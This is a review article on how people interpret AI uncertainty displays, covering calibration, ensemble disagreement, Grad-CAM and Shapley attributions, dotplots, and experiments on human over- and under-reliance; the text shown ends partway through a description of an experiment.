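# How people read displays of AI uncertainty: confidence displays, ensemble agreement and attribution heatmaps

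## What the displays show and what calibrated trust means

An AI system that advises people might answer that a scan shows cancer or that a house is worth €400,000. Many systems also show information to help people decide whether to accept the answer, commonly a percentage, a range of possible values, a count of models that agree, or a coloured map over an image. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine run experiments on how people read these displays. They mainly want to know whether people who see one accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones more reliably than people who see only the answer.

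Suppose a doctor examines a chest scan that shows a small lung nodule, and an AI system answers "malignant". Four displays could accompany that answer.

- **A confidence score**: "malignant, 80%". The number comes from the model's own output for the answer it ranks highest.
- **A range or distribution**: the nodule measures 8 mm now, and the system predicts 11 mm in a year, with a 90% range of 9 to 14 mm. It comes from a model that predicts a spread of outcomes, which the display can also draw in full as a curve or a set of dots.
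- **Ensemble agreement**: "3 of 4 models answer malignant". Developers get it by running several models on the same scan and counting their answers.
- **A saliency heatmap**: red over the nodule, blue elsewhere. The colours come from scores for how much each region of the image contributed to the answer "malignant".

The confidence score and the range give explicit probabilities, while the number of models that agree only suggests one. The heatmap contains no probability, though it looks as if it might.

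### Confidence scores and calibration

A neural network that chooses between answers first computes a raw score for each of them, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the confidence score. The calculation does not guarantee that this score matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated when the two match, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, accuracy is defined only over a set of predictions, so no one can check the calibration of a single answer.

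Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were more accurate but worse calibrated than earlier ones. On standard tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy often exceeded ten percentage points. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same constant, which developers choose using a separate set of cases. For example, if a model with two possible answers gives one of them 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. The top answer stays the same. Not all newer designs share the fault. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a more recent kind of image model, are better calibrated than the older convolutional networks, so whoever builds a display has to test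 the particular model behind it.

Even when a score is calibrated, so that 70% of the answers at confidence 0.7 are right, it does not show the doctor which 30% will be wrong (*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, 2025). A calibrated model can also be useless as a guide. If 80% of the nodules in a clinic are benign, a model that always answers "benign, 80%" is perfectly calibrated for that clinic's patients, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same score. Temperature scaling does not fix these problems. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) explain in *JUCAL* that it cannot change how cases are ranked by uncertainty, so a model can look well calibrated on average while its confidence is too high on unfamiliar inputs and too low on familiar ones.

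### Ranges for numbers

The probability that a numerical answer is exactly right is close to zero and therefore uninformative. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence, which concerns the belief that a given prediction is correct, from uncertainty, which concerns the range of outcomes that could occur. A price estimate of €400,000 may lead a reader to decide differently if its 90% range is €250,000 to €550,000 rather than €370,000 to €430,000.

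Ranges can also be calibrated. A model's 90% ranges are calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. Very wide ranges can pass that test easily, so width matters too. A range also doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. If a house will fetch either €300,000 or €500,000 depending on a planning decision, a plot of the full distribution shows that prices in between are not expected, but a range does not.

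### Ensembles: votes, spread and two kinds of uncertainty

Developers usually build an ensemble by training several models on the same task from different random starting points, or on different samples of the data. They can then summarise the members' answers by the share of votes or by the spread of predicted probabilities. The share of votes is the proportion of members that put the same answer first. The spread measures how far apart the members' probabilities are, for instance by their variance. The share of votes does not reflect the size of those probabilities, so four members that each give "malignant" a probability of 0.51 vote unanimously, just as four members at 0.99 do.

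Averaging the probabilities also hides whether the ensemble's members disagree. Suppose four members put the nodule's probability of malignancy at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while the four members of another ensemble all put it at 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 in the first ensemble and zero in the second. A doctor who sees only "50%" cannot tell the two cases apart. Heiss and colleagues compare the first to a group of doctors who give contradictory diagnoses and the second to a group who all find the case too uncertain to diagnose.

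These two conditions are usually called epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, such as too few training examples that resemble the case. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself. Holstein and colleagues illustrate them with an aunt who sells rural houses and gives a wide price range for a luxury flat in the city. Her range may be wide because she has never sold such a flat, which is epistemic uncertainty, or because such flats sell for very different prices, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A second adviser with the right experience can fill the gap in the aunt's knowledge but can't reduce the variation in prices.

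The standard formula splits the total into these two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$, $\bar p$ is the mean, and $H$ is entropy, which runs from 0 bits for a certain yes/no outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin. Both example ensembles have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. When every member predicts 0.5, the whole bit is aleatoric. When the members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, each member's entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 is epistemic. Some researchers use variance for the epistemic part instead, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) does for climate forecasts. A working system can display all of these quantities because they can be calculated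 without knowing the true answer.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than their textbook definitions suggest. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain. But when a model predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month, much of the apparent randomness disappears once the developers add the location. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the definition also fails in the other direction, because more data may not remove epistemic uncertainty. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden yes/no fact fixes every label in a second region. More data from the first region doesn't help predict the labels in the second, but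 one observation from the second region is enough to determine them all.

Young's results on ensembles matter more for displays. If training drives every member to the same predictions, the spread falls to zero while the lack of knowledge remains. If the members fit their training data exactly, the spread is noise left over from their random starting values, and a training setting controls its size. Poor image quality can also make members disagree, so *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, does not attribute ensemble disagreement to either kind of uncertainty. Members with similar training can also agree on a wrong answer. "3 of 4 models agree" is therefore a count, and it can be read as a probability only after someone has compared such counts with outcomes.

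### Heatmaps: influence without probability

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. For a table of facts about a person, designers often draw the scores as bars that add up to the model's output. For an image, they draw a saliency heatmap. The best-known method for making one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed for convolutional networks (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern in the image.

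1. Choose an answer $c$, say "malignant", and take its logit $y^c$.
2. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient: how much $y^c$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map to get one weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

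$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the result, a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, to the size of the image and colour it.

Between steps 4 and 5, most software rescales the map. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example for the Keras programming library, divides the map by its largest value. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this formula and a variant that also subtracts the smallest value. Either way, the strongest point of each map becomes 1 and gets the brightest colour, whether its raw value was 0.2 or 20.

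Two scans can have equally vivid heatmaps even when the model's confidence in them is very different. For example, logits of 5.00 for malignant and 4.96 for benign give a softmax confidence of 51%, while logits of 5.00 and 0.40 give 99%. Only the benign logit differs between the two scans, but Grad-CAM for "malignant" starts from the malignant logit alone. Rescaling then removes any difference in strength between the raw maps.

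Researchers have documented the effect in real systems. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining YOLO*, examined a road-scene detector that mistook a red poster with white lettering for a truck. With the default rescaling, the heatmap was bright, suggesting that the detector was highly confident in its mistake. On a scale shared by the whole set of images, the heatmap was much fainter, showing that the detection was weak. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) describes how rescaling puts red areas on scans that contain no abnormality, because red marks whatever is relatively highest. Selvaraju and colleagues give an extreme example, which they present as a strength of their method, Grad-CAM. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and both animals almost none. The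 Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat.

Putting the heatmaps on a common scale partly fixes this problem. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, correlated the total brightness of Grad-CAM maps with the model's logits. With a scale taken from the whole dataset, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.98 on lung scans and from 0.75 to 0.995 on pictures of cats and dogs. On handwritten digits it was negative both before and after the change. Even where brightness tracks the logit closely, it doesn't show the probability of an answer, which also depends on the logits of the other answers. Raw Grad-CAM maps can even go dark as the network's output approaches 1, because the gradients vanish there, as *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated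 Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports.

A saliency heatmap shows influence, not probability. Red marks the regions that raised the score for this answer more than other regions did. A certainty map may use the same colours to show the model's confidence at each point of the image.

People still had a reason to hope that attributions would expose doubtful answers. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) suggest that when a model has little to go on, no feature might stand out, and the ambivalent explanation would warn the person. An image heatmap can also raise doubt by highlighting the wrong part of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps showed that it used faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy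 on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

That example is about finding a fault in a model, which developers can do at leisure over many images. Rejecting one wrong answer is harder, because the person must know where the red should be and the wrong answer must produce a scattered or misplaced map. In the Grad-CAM paper's trust experiment, 54 online workers compared explanations from a stronger and a weaker network and tended to rate the stronger one as more reliable. The experiment did not test whether people could reject a wrong answer, because Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly.

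### Trust, reliance and a hundred cases

Much design work on displays had the simpler goal of raising trust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) trace this goal in visualization research to an assumption that people would be critical of AI and slow to adopt it. They now also see uncritical users, including clinicians who unconditionally trusted a healthcare model in cases where Marai's team knew its predictions were wrong.

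Trust is a belief, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour: the person accepts the AI's answer, switches to it, or does neither. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and stress that the two can come apart. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and it can fail in two ways, each with its own rate:

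- the **over-reliance rate** is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept;
- the **under-reliance rate** is the share of the AI's right answers that people reject.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no cases, the AI is right 80 times. A person who rejects its answer gives the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer always yields a correct decision. Without a display, people accept 60% of both the right and the wrong answers. Display A raises both figures to 80%. Display B raises acceptance of right answers to 80% and cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 30%.

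| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 48 | 12 | 40% | 60% | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Display A | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Display B | 64 | 6 | 20% | 30% | 64 + 14 = 78 |

Display A adds twelve correct decisions, but people who see it are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept more of both. If people accept a share $r$ of all answers, whether right or wrong, they get $80r + 20(1-r) = 20 + 60r$ cases right, so accepting more answers raises the total as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right in only 40 cases, the same increase in acceptance lowers the total from 48 to 44. For the original AI, a confidence score fixed at "80%" for every case would be perfectly calibrated, yet it could have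 the same effect as Display A.

Calibrated trust means that a person is more willing to accept an answer when it is more likely to be right. It is a property of the person's judgement, whereas calibration in the earlier sense is a property of the model. Zhang and colleagues insist that this goal is distinct from enhancing trust, and they cite a real counterpart of Display A. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Showing people the AI's answer, its accuracy or various explanations improved their decisions by making them accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

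Whether an experiment can detect this depends on the measure it uses. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported, improves under both displays. The agreement rate, which eight reported, would favor Display A, because people accept 80 answers with it and 70 with Display B. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Even with Display B, people get two fewer decisions right than the 80 they would get right by accepting every answer. To beat the AI alone while accepting the same share of right answers, they would have to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong ones. That usually requires complementarity, which means that the person does better than the AI on the cases where the AI is weak.

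Neither rate shows whether the AI changed the person's answer. If a person had already reached the right answer, accepting the AI's identical answer still counts as appropriate reliance. Most recent experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer first. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design: how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who first guesses €300,000, sees €400,000 and settles on €350,000 has a weight of 0.5. That figure is the same whether the advice was good or bad, so the experiments described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible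 AI* (2025) measure reliance on desirable and undesirable advice separately.

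## Predicting incomes: a confidence score against feature attributions

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence score or a feature attribution helps people decide when to trust an AI. Participants read facts about a real person from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers wanted people and the AI to perform about equally well, unlike in Lai and Tan's deception experiment, where the AI was far better.

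### The experiment with confidence scores

The first experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each case, they saw a table of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Because they were not experts on incomes, the table also showed how many people out of 10 with each attribute earned more than $50,000. Participants gained 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

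After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 test cases. They made their own prediction, saw the AI's information, chose either their own prediction or the AI's as final, and then learned the right answer. Zhang's team divided them into eight groups of nine, which differed in three ways:

- Half saw a confidence score, in the form "correct N times out of 10" on similar people, a wording that experiments on skin cancer screening have compared with percentages.
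- Half saw the AI's prediction. The others had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
- Half worked with a model that had no data on marital status, the most important attribute, and knew that they had this extra information.

The study drew eight cases from each of five confidence levels, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so participants saw many more low-confidence cases than they normally would. The model was right 75% of the time on these cases, compared with about 84% on ordinary census data. A calibrated model should score 75% when its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

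Zhang's team measured behaviour in two ways. The **switch percentage** is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's prediction. For participants who could not see the prediction, it is the share of all cases they handed over to the AI. The **agreement percentage** is the share of all cases in which the final prediction matches the AI's. Suppose a participant agrees with the AI from the start in 28 of 40 cases and switches in 3 of the other 12. The switch percentage is then 25%, while the agreement percentage is 78%, mostly because of the 28 cases of initial agreement.

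Zhang's team said that both of these measure trust. Papantonis and Belle (2023) argue in *Why not both?* that they measure reliance instead, and that agreement is only a weak sign of reliance. In their experiment, people rated their reliance on the model below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the cases where they agreed with it.

### Reliance followed the score, but accuracy stayed the same

Participants who saw no confidence score switched about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, although below 60% it seemed to make people switch slightly less. This dependence on confidence level would very rarely arise by chance (interaction F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). The same pattern held even when participants had to hand over cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

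By this measure the score did calibrate trust, mainly by making people rely more on the AI's high-confidence answers. But it did not make the final predictions more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI alone 75%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people with AI help were right 73% of the time in this experiment, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

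Zhang's team explain this by the overlap between the cases that were hard for the AI and those that were hard for people. When the AI was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so the extra switching affected few cases. When it was unsure, people were unsure too, and on average they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. Knowing marital status did not give people enough of an advantage. The model without it was still right 83% of the time on ordinary data, one percentage point less than the full model.

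### When a low score can improve decisions

A low score helps only if the person can do better than the AI on the cases that receive it. Suppose the AI is right in 55% of its low-confidence cases. Handing 100 of them to a person who is right in 50% loses five correct answers. Handing them to a person who is right in 70% gains fifteen. In general, the change in the number of correct answers is

$$\Delta = n\,(h - q)$$

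where $n$ is the number of cases handed over, $h$ is the person's accuracy on them and $q$ is the AI's. If the model is calibrated, $q$ equals its average confidence in those cases, so the handover pays off when the person's accuracy is higher than the score. On yes/no questions the score for the AI's answer never falls below 50%, so a person who is no better than a coin toss on the hard cases cannot help.

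Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this condition holds. In the following hypothetical example, two people are equally accurate on average, but only one complements the AI.

| | Right on 100 low-confidence cases | Right on 100 high-confidence cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy if the person decides the low-confidence cases and the AI the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 95 | 75% | |
| Person A | 50 | 80 | 65% | 72.5% |
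| Person B | 70 | 60 | 65% | 82.5% |

Like person A, Zhang's participants could have used a perfectly readable score to see when to doubt the AI, but it wouldn't have given them a better answer. The null result on accuracy is therefore weak evidence against confidence scores in general, because a score could do little to improve accuracy on this task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

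### Shapley-value bars

Zhang's second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart. Each attribute had a bar, which was orange if the attribute pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000 and blue if it pushed the prediction towards one below. A longer bar meant a stronger push. Another bar showed the starting point, which was blue because a person with average attributes is unlikely to earn more than $50,000.

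The lengths were Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. To calculate them for a prediction, the software starts from the model's average output and adds the facts about the person one at a time, recording how much each fact changes the output. The change can depend on the order. Suppose that marital status adds 1.2 if it comes first and occupation then adds 0.4, whereas occupation adds 0.8 if it comes first and marital status then adds 0.8. The Shapley value of each attribute is its average over all possible orders: 1.0 for marital status and 0.6 for occupation. Every order leads from the same starting point to the same final output, so the averages must also add up to it:

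$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8}\phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the person $x$, $\phi_0$ is the starting point and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of attribute $i$.

The model's confidence is thus present in the chart, but the reader has to work it out. Suppose the bars show log-odds, a scale on which zero means 50%, and consider two people for whom the three attributes missing from the table contribute nothing:

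| | Start | Marital status | Occupation | Education | Age | Hours | Sum | Confidence in "above $50,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Second person | −1.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +2.2 | 90% |

A reader can see that the first answer is doubtful by subtracting the lengths of the blue bars from those of the orange bars, but one who only checks whether the longest orange bar makes sense will find a plausible reason in both charts. A Grad-CAM heatmap lacks the information needed for this subtraction.

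Zhang's team showed the attribution bars to only nine people, recruited separately, and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one with a confidence score and one with neither display. All three groups saw the AI's predictions. The people with bars switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, much like those with neither display (p = .66), and less often than those with the score (p < .001). Final accuracy was slightly lower with the bars, but the groups did not differ significantly.

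Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the bars, but the comparison suggests that the bars affected reliance less than the score did. Zhang's team offer a likely reason. In two charts they reproduce for low-confidence predictions, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, which is sensible and would appear just as often in confident predictions. They also suspect that some participants found the chart overwhelming or ignored it.

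### Adding explanations to a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 participants and about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people achieved alone. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases supporting the AI's answer for reviews and short arguments written by one of the researchers for logic questions.

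People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as Display A did in the earlier example of a hundred cases. However, no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence score, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the score.

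Bansal's team also tried adapting the explanations to the AI's confidence. When confidence was below a threshold (about 89% for the reviews), the display highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to solve these cases themselves and notice the AI's high-confidence mistakes, and the extra highlighting may not have helped with either.

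Papantonis and Belle returned to the income task with 112 participants, raising the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They gave four groups increasing amounts of information:

1. the model's prediction;
2. the prediction and its confidence score;
3. the same, plus how often the model was right when it predicted each income class (91% for "less" and 59% for "more");
4. all of this, plus Shapley-value charts for the case at hand and for the model as a whole.

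The model was right in 75% of the cases. With its help, the three groups that saw confidence scores did significantly better than 75%, but the group that saw only predictions did not. Papantonis and Belle therefore found some benefit from showing confidence, unlike Zhang's team. However, their third and fourth groups started with higher accuracy and did not significantly improve on their own first answers. The charts did not improve accuracy further.

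The charts helped people understand the model. In the group with charts, 64% correctly identified which attribute had mattered most for a particular prediction, while nobody in the other groups did. People with charts were also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying what would change them, but they were no better at recognising its mistakes. When both they and the model were confident, their accuracy fell significantly after they saw its advice, which Papantonis and Belle tentatively attribute to over-reliance.

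A chart could instead highlight information the person is missing. Researchers at the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) have adapted Shapley-value explanations to show which information complements what people already use.

### People's confidence in themselves

A person who disagrees with an AI has to weigh its confidence against their own. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of certain cases and the person in 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. Only the AI is right in $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$ of the cases, and only the person is right in $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$. The AI is therefore right in $24/38$, or about 63%, of their disagreements. Following it is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than if it were right in 80% of them. Under these assumptions, the best rule is to follow whichever of the two is more likely to be right, so people need to judge their own accuracy as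 well as the AI's.

Papantonis and Belle found that people's own confidence affected their reported reliance on the model more than the model's confidence did. People reported 7.8% less reliance when they were confident, while high model confidence raised reliance by only 2.4%. Advice helped most when the person was unsure and the model was confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that each extra point of initial self-confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Explanations in that experiment raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

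The AI's confidence can also change how sure people feel about their final decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, by at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to their confidence.

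In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested confidence scores again on the original income task, showing the AI's confidence to 50 of their 94 participants. As in Zhang's experiment, the score did not significantly change accuracy. It reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and Ma's team think this may be because the score reminded people that the AI was uncertain. Zhang's participants had switched to the AI more often overall when they saw the score, so the results conflict on whether a score raises or lowers reliance. One difference between the experiments is that Zhang's participants learned the right answer after every case.

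Ma's team then tried to calibrate people's confidence in themselves. In an experiment with 117 participants, about half first did a practice session that gave them the right answers and showed them when they had been too confident or not confident enough. Afterwards they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and they rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. But they did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong answers, and they made more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading.

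Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, but their own first predictions were already 78% accurate, and the AI's advice did not significantly improve on them. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice at predicting incomes.

Even people whose knowledge complements the AI's need confidence scores that are informative when they and the AI disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents on questions designed so that each side could make up for the other's weaknesses. Players and agents together did better than either alone. But when they disagreed, choosing the answer by the agent's confidence score was hardly better than chance. The players did learn something from experience, as eight of the nine teams gained points by barring unreliable agents from answering on their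 own.

### What larger collections of experiments show

Meta-analyses support parts of this picture. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed the second result.

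Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This fits the condition for complementarity, although overall accuracy is only a rough guide to who is better on the AI's weak cases. The comparison of displays is also indirect, because experiments with and without confidence scores differed in many other ways.

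Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw an AI's answers with people who also saw explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance very slightly (g = 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag's analysis covers far more people than Zhang's nine and makes a large average benefit from explanations unlikely, though particular designs might still help.

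One such design might let people learn from their mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro's team had collected. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case. When people saw explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero.

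Feedback is not enough, because participants in both Zhang's and Bansal's experiments received it and explanations still did not improve their accuracy. None of the 74 studies compared the same display with and without feedback, so the difference that Berger's team found could have other causes.

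## Dotplots, distributions and ranges in prediction tasks

A confidence score reduces uncertainty to one number. Designers can also show uncertainty as a range or a full distribution, which contains more information but takes more effort to read. Researchers have tested whether people read these displays correctly and, less often, whether the displays improve their decisions.

### Misread ranges and the idea behind dotplots

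Designers usually draw a range as an error bar or a shaded band around the predicted value. In a bell-shaped forecast, the middle half of a 95% range holds about 67% of the probability, the outer half holds about 28%, and the other 5% lies outside the range. But readers can easily assume that all values inside the range are equally likely and that values outside it are impossible.

*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which even researchers misinterpreted confidence intervals, the ranges statisticians put around an estimate. In other experiments it cites, people had trouble judging averages and the spread of errors from bar charts with error bars.

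Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, proposed the quantile dotplot for phone apps that predict when a bus will arrive. To draw one with 20 dots, the software can divide the predicted distribution into 20 equally likely parts and place a dot at the midpoint of each:

$$x_i = F^{-1}\left(\frac{i-0.5}{20}\right), \quad i = 1, \dots, 20$$

Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration for a charting language, shows a bus's predicted arrival time as 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. Dots that fall close together pile up, so the tallest piles are over the most likely times. People can also count the dots as outcomes, so a rider who is willing to miss the bus 2 times out of 20 counts two dots from the left and reaches the stop at that time. With a smooth curve, the rider would have to judge by eye where the first 10% of the area under it ends.

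In an experiment by Kay and colleagues, people's probability estimates had a variance about 1.15 times lower with dotplots than with smooth curves. This gain is modest, and someone who reads a probability precisely may still decide badly. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues therefore tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). With dotplots, the quality of each person's decisions had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for people who were shown no uncertainty information. Cumulative plots, which show the probability that a bus will have arrived by each minute, did nearly as well.

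Both kinds of plot worked better than sentences, whose usefulness depended on the probability they gave. For example, "a 90% chance that the bus comes after minute 6" helps a rider who accepts a 10% risk of missing the bus. A rider going to a job interview may accept only a 2% risk, and can't tell from the sentence when to arrive.

### The same probability drawn in four ways

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty displays on people making decisions with an AI's help. Participants, recruited online through Prolific, read a description of a person and chose between two answers. Depending on their group, they judged people's incomes from census data (where the AI was right 88% of the time), the credit risk of loan applicants (76%), or whether students would pass a class (82%). Guessing would have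 been right half the time.

Each participant had 8 practice cases and 40 test cases. After every choice, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then learned the right answer. Everyone received $5 regardless of how well they did.

To measure the AI's uncertainty about a case, the researchers made 100 copies of the person's record, each with small random changes, and ran the model on each copy. This gave them 100 slightly different probabilities for the same answer, which they could show as a single estimate or as a distribution.

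The first experiment assigned 445 participants to one of three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, or the prediction with a single probability drawn beside it. Showing the prediction made people much more accurate (t(436) = 9.91, p < .0001), by about 1.15 standard deviations as estimated from the t statistic and group sizes. Adding the probability raised accuracy by about another 0.27 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (t(436) = 2.36, p = .049). People who saw the probability also matched their confidence to their accuracy better, and they did not take significantly longer to decide.

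These results don't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the probability and 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than the AI. The others would have done at least as well by accepting every answer, so the display could have helped them in the same way as Display A in the earlier example. Marusich and colleagues did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and participants did not give their own answers before they saw the AI's. The better match between confidence and accuracy is a hint that people learned which answers to doubt.

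In the second experiment, all 600 participants saw the AI's uncertainty, half as a single probability and half as a distribution. In each half, some people saw a needle display and others a dotplot. The needle display drew the distribution as a uniform range, while the dotplot showed its shape. Marusich's team had preregistered two predictions: that people would do better with distributions than with single probabilities, and better with a distribution drawn as dots than as a range.

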